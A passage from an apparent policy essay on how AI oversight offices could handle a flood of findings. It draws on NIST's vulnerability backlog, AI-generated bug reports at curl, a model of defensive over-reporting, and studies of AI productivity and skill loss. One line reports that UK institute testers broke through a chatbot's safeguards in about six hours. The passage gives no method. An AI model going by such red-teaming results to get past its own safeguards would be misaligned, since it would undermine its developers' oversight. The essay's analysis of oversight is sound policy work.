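The time from a finding to a decision, including a decision to do nothing, would be a better measure than headcount. Peru's communications and energy regulators already publish something similar for public consultations. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes their "matrix of comments", which lists each submission and explains why the regulator accepted or dismissed it. An oversight body could keep a similar list for its findings, in confidence where necessary. An entry that stayed blank for three months would show where the office was stuck, but it wouldn't explain the delay.

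### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Software security is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when AI makes findings easy to produce. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies worldwide took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that 32 government services in Britain went down for a time. Officials understood the danger and acted within hours, but organizations switch a service off when they know about a flaw and can't repair it in time. Better prioritizing would have made little difference, because everyone already knew this problem was the most urgent.

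Two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The total doesn't show how many flaws the pilots found but left open, so it is hard to tell whether repairs kept pace with discovery.

NIST, the US center's parent agency, has a longer record of falling behind. Its National Vulnerability Database takes publicly reported software flaws and adds the information defenders need to set priorities, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment. The work slowed sharply in February 2024, and a backlog of thousands of flaws built up. NIST brought in a contractor and returned to its earlier pace, but submissions grew by 32% in 2024, so that pace was no longer enough. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 flaws, far more than in any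 earlier year, but about 48,000 were reported.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. The rest stay in the database with no date set for analysis, and NIST moved most of the old backlog into this unscheduled group. NIST had said in 2025 that it was exploring machine learning for some of the processing, but it reduced the queue by deciding which flaws to leave unanalyzed.

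That decision is risky because attackers may next use a flaw outside the priority groups. An oversight body with too many incident reports could adopt a similar rule, and a language model could apply it. Officials would still have to choose the priorities, and they have far less history to guide them than NIST has with software flaws.

### What happened at curl

The curl project maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a handful of volunteers examine every report of a security flaw. By mid-2025, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of the reports were AI-written junk and that only about one in 20 described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people each spent an hour on every report, the team would need about 60 hours of work to find one real flaw.

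Curl paid rewards for confirmed flaws, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. It stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In the spring, Stenberg said that most of the junk reports had gone, but that good reports, many of them about flaws found with AI, were arriving in such numbers that they took up hours of his day.

An AI filter might have helped curl's team in 2025, when it spent its time dismissing bogus reports. It would help much less with a queue of real flaws, because each one needs a repair approved by someone who knows the code. The junk declined mostly because curl changed what people gained by reporting and because reporters had better tools, rather than because AI sorted the inbox. An oversight body whose scanners improve should likewise expect fewer false alarms but more cases that need a specialist.

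### Crying wolf

People who report to an authority can also overload it deliberately. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models banks that must report possible money laundering to the authorities. The bank knows how suspicious a transaction looks, but the authorities see only the report. The law fines a bank for failing to report a transaction later shown to be laundering, but not for filing useless reports.

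In a simplified version, a bank reports a transaction when

chance of laundering × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose a report costs $50 and the fine for failing to report laundering is $50,000. The bank then reports every transaction with more than a 0.1% chance of being laundering. Raising the fine tenfold lowers that threshold to 0.01%. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports nearly everything, and the authority learns almost nothing about which transactions the bank suspects.

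In a hypothetical case, an authority can investigate 100 reports. If a bank sends only the 100 transactions it finds most suspicious, and eight of them are laundering, the authority finds all eight. If the bank sends 5,000 reports that include ten cases of laundering, and the authority picks 100 at random, it finds 0.2 cases on average. Takáts pointed to the United States, where fines and reports rose after the 2001 Patriot Act while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, because other things also changed in those years. He recommended lower fines and a fee for each report.

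His model does not include AI, but the formula suggests what cheap language models would do. If software cuts the cost of writing a report from $50 to $5, the threshold falls tenfold, just as it would if the fine rose tenfold. The authority could also use software to pick the 100 reports worth investigating. This would work if the reports contained the signs that made the bank suspicious, but a bank that reports defensively has little reason to include them, and software cannot recover what the bank left out.

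The problem in frontier AI so far has been too few reports. OpenAI, for example, did not report the RubyGems episode. Penalties for failing to report are a reasonable response, but a short deadline, a heavy fine and agents that write reports at almost no cost could turn ten reports a year into thousands. Requiring the company to rank its incidents by seriousness, and to explain its highest rankings, would preserve some of the information that Takáts feared losing. Officials could then check the ranking against a random sample.

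### More work started than finished

In software development, too, not all activity leads to results. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that the number of pull requests they opened rose to 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and another developer usually has to review it before it takes effect. If reviewers could handle only the old volume, 52% of pull requests at the new volume would be left waiting for review.

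Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At those rates, developers produced less than half as many releases per unit of activity as before, though the typical loss may be smaller because 180% is the largest increase they found. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products without leading to a release, and new software may take time to find users. Even so, an office that judged its tools by the number of documents they read would be measuring activity rather than finished work.

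Government trials have mostly measured how much time people believe they saved, which is weaker evidence still. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If AI Office staff saved as much in a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, the office would gain the equivalent of eight or nine people.

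The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000-license trial more closely. Its staff also reported saving time, and most were satisfied with the tool. When evaluators compared people doing set tasks, Copilot users summarized reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides faster but less accurately, and analyzed data in Excel more slowly and with worse results. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement either.

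The evaluation could have missed a small effect, because nobody has a good measure of a policy department's output. The saved minutes may also have gone into better work, or into tasks that people would otherwise have dropped. The tools have improved since then. An oversight body can measure its output more easily than a whole department can, by counting completed reviews, the days each took and the planted errors that reviewers caught, before and after it adopts a tool.

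### Where experienced reviewers will come from

If tools do most of the reading, junior reviewers may never gain the experience they need to check those tools. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin 2026), a study done with Anthropic, tested for a similar loss of learning over a much shorter period. In it, 52 mostly junior software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the group with the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI output needs most. The assistant did not make the developers significantly faster.

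People who had the assistant write the code learned least, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, did about as well as people without it. These groups were small, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious to begin with.

A larger experiment supports the idea that design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI for their mathematics practice. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam taken without AI, its users scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without it. The hinting version improved practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

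AI can also teach better than a class. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had written the tutor's lessons carefully and given it the correct solutions. An office has no answer key for most safety files, so a tutor could more easily teach new staff how evaluations work than which omissions should worry them.

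None of these experiments followed professionals for years, so long-term loss of judgment is a reasonable worry but not an established fact. People may also gain some of the relevant experience quickly. According to The Indian Express, a 25-year-old leads a team of testers at the UK institute, and his team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Reviewers of safety files rarely get the quick feedback that these testers do, so they may need many more cases to learn as much.

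An office could protect some of this practice by having junior staff read one file in ten without the tool and write down their concerns before they see the model's. Each such reading would take 240 hours instead of 24, and the extra 216 hours is a lot for a small office. Reading two chapters of every file unaided would take less time. To find out whether it works, the office could randomly assign new staff to either approach for six months, then test how well both groups find planted errors without any tool.

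### Ways to strengthen an office

Secondments are the quickest way for an office to bring in judgment it lacks. An engineer from a developer who joins for a year knows how companies run their tests and where the results tend to be weak. But she may favor her former or future employer, and the evidence von Knebel cites on this risk is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to be competent. However, commissioners who later took jobs in an industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. The office also loses the engineer's knowledge when she leaves, unless she spent part of the year training colleagues.

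IFP's proposal would instead send the center's own staff to work inside frontier companies. They would bring what they learned back to the government if it could keep them, but developers pay more and might hire the best of them before the year was over.

Expert panels are cheap and quick to set up, and they can cover subjects for which an office will never employ anyone full time. Europe's Scientific Panel has 60 members, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. But it first met only around the time enforcement began, and a panel can't make an office understand or follow its advice. The advice also depends on who the members are. Von Knebel describes an earlier EU expert group on AI that had four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

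In-house research is slower and more expensive, but the office's own staff keep the experience, which is the reason to prefer it under Cohen and Levinthal's theory. The UK institute is the best example. It published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It could do so because it had spent more than two years building its own tests. A partnership can supply money and equipment for such work, but the office may come to depend on its partner. Britain's planned biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government, according to Nation.Cymru, so the companies could provide two-thirds of its funding. The laboratory will work on defenses against pathogens and will not oversee those companies, but a regulator funded this way would have trouble defending its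 independence.

Governments could also adopt AI tools earlier. Officials who already use them know their typical mistakes, and an office that starts in a quiet year has time to test a tool, negotiate with several suppliers and protect its data. An office that starts during a crisis will probably skip some of this. The main objection is that officials who depend on a company's model may hesitate to restrict the company. An AI Office that did most of its reading with one developer's model would slow its own work by ordering that model's withdrawal. Keeping a second supplier ready and practicing some reviews without AI would make that order easier to give. Critics also argue that governments mainly lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence, in which case better tools would change little.

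A group of nine outside advisers told the Commission in October 2026 that efficiency gains from AI depend on administrative change, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). They want it to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year. The AI Office would be a sensible volunteer, because it can judge AI tools better than most departments and could test them on its queue of developers' replies. But those developers will probably have released several more generations of models by the end of 2027, and the office will need a way to handle the findings long before the trials end.
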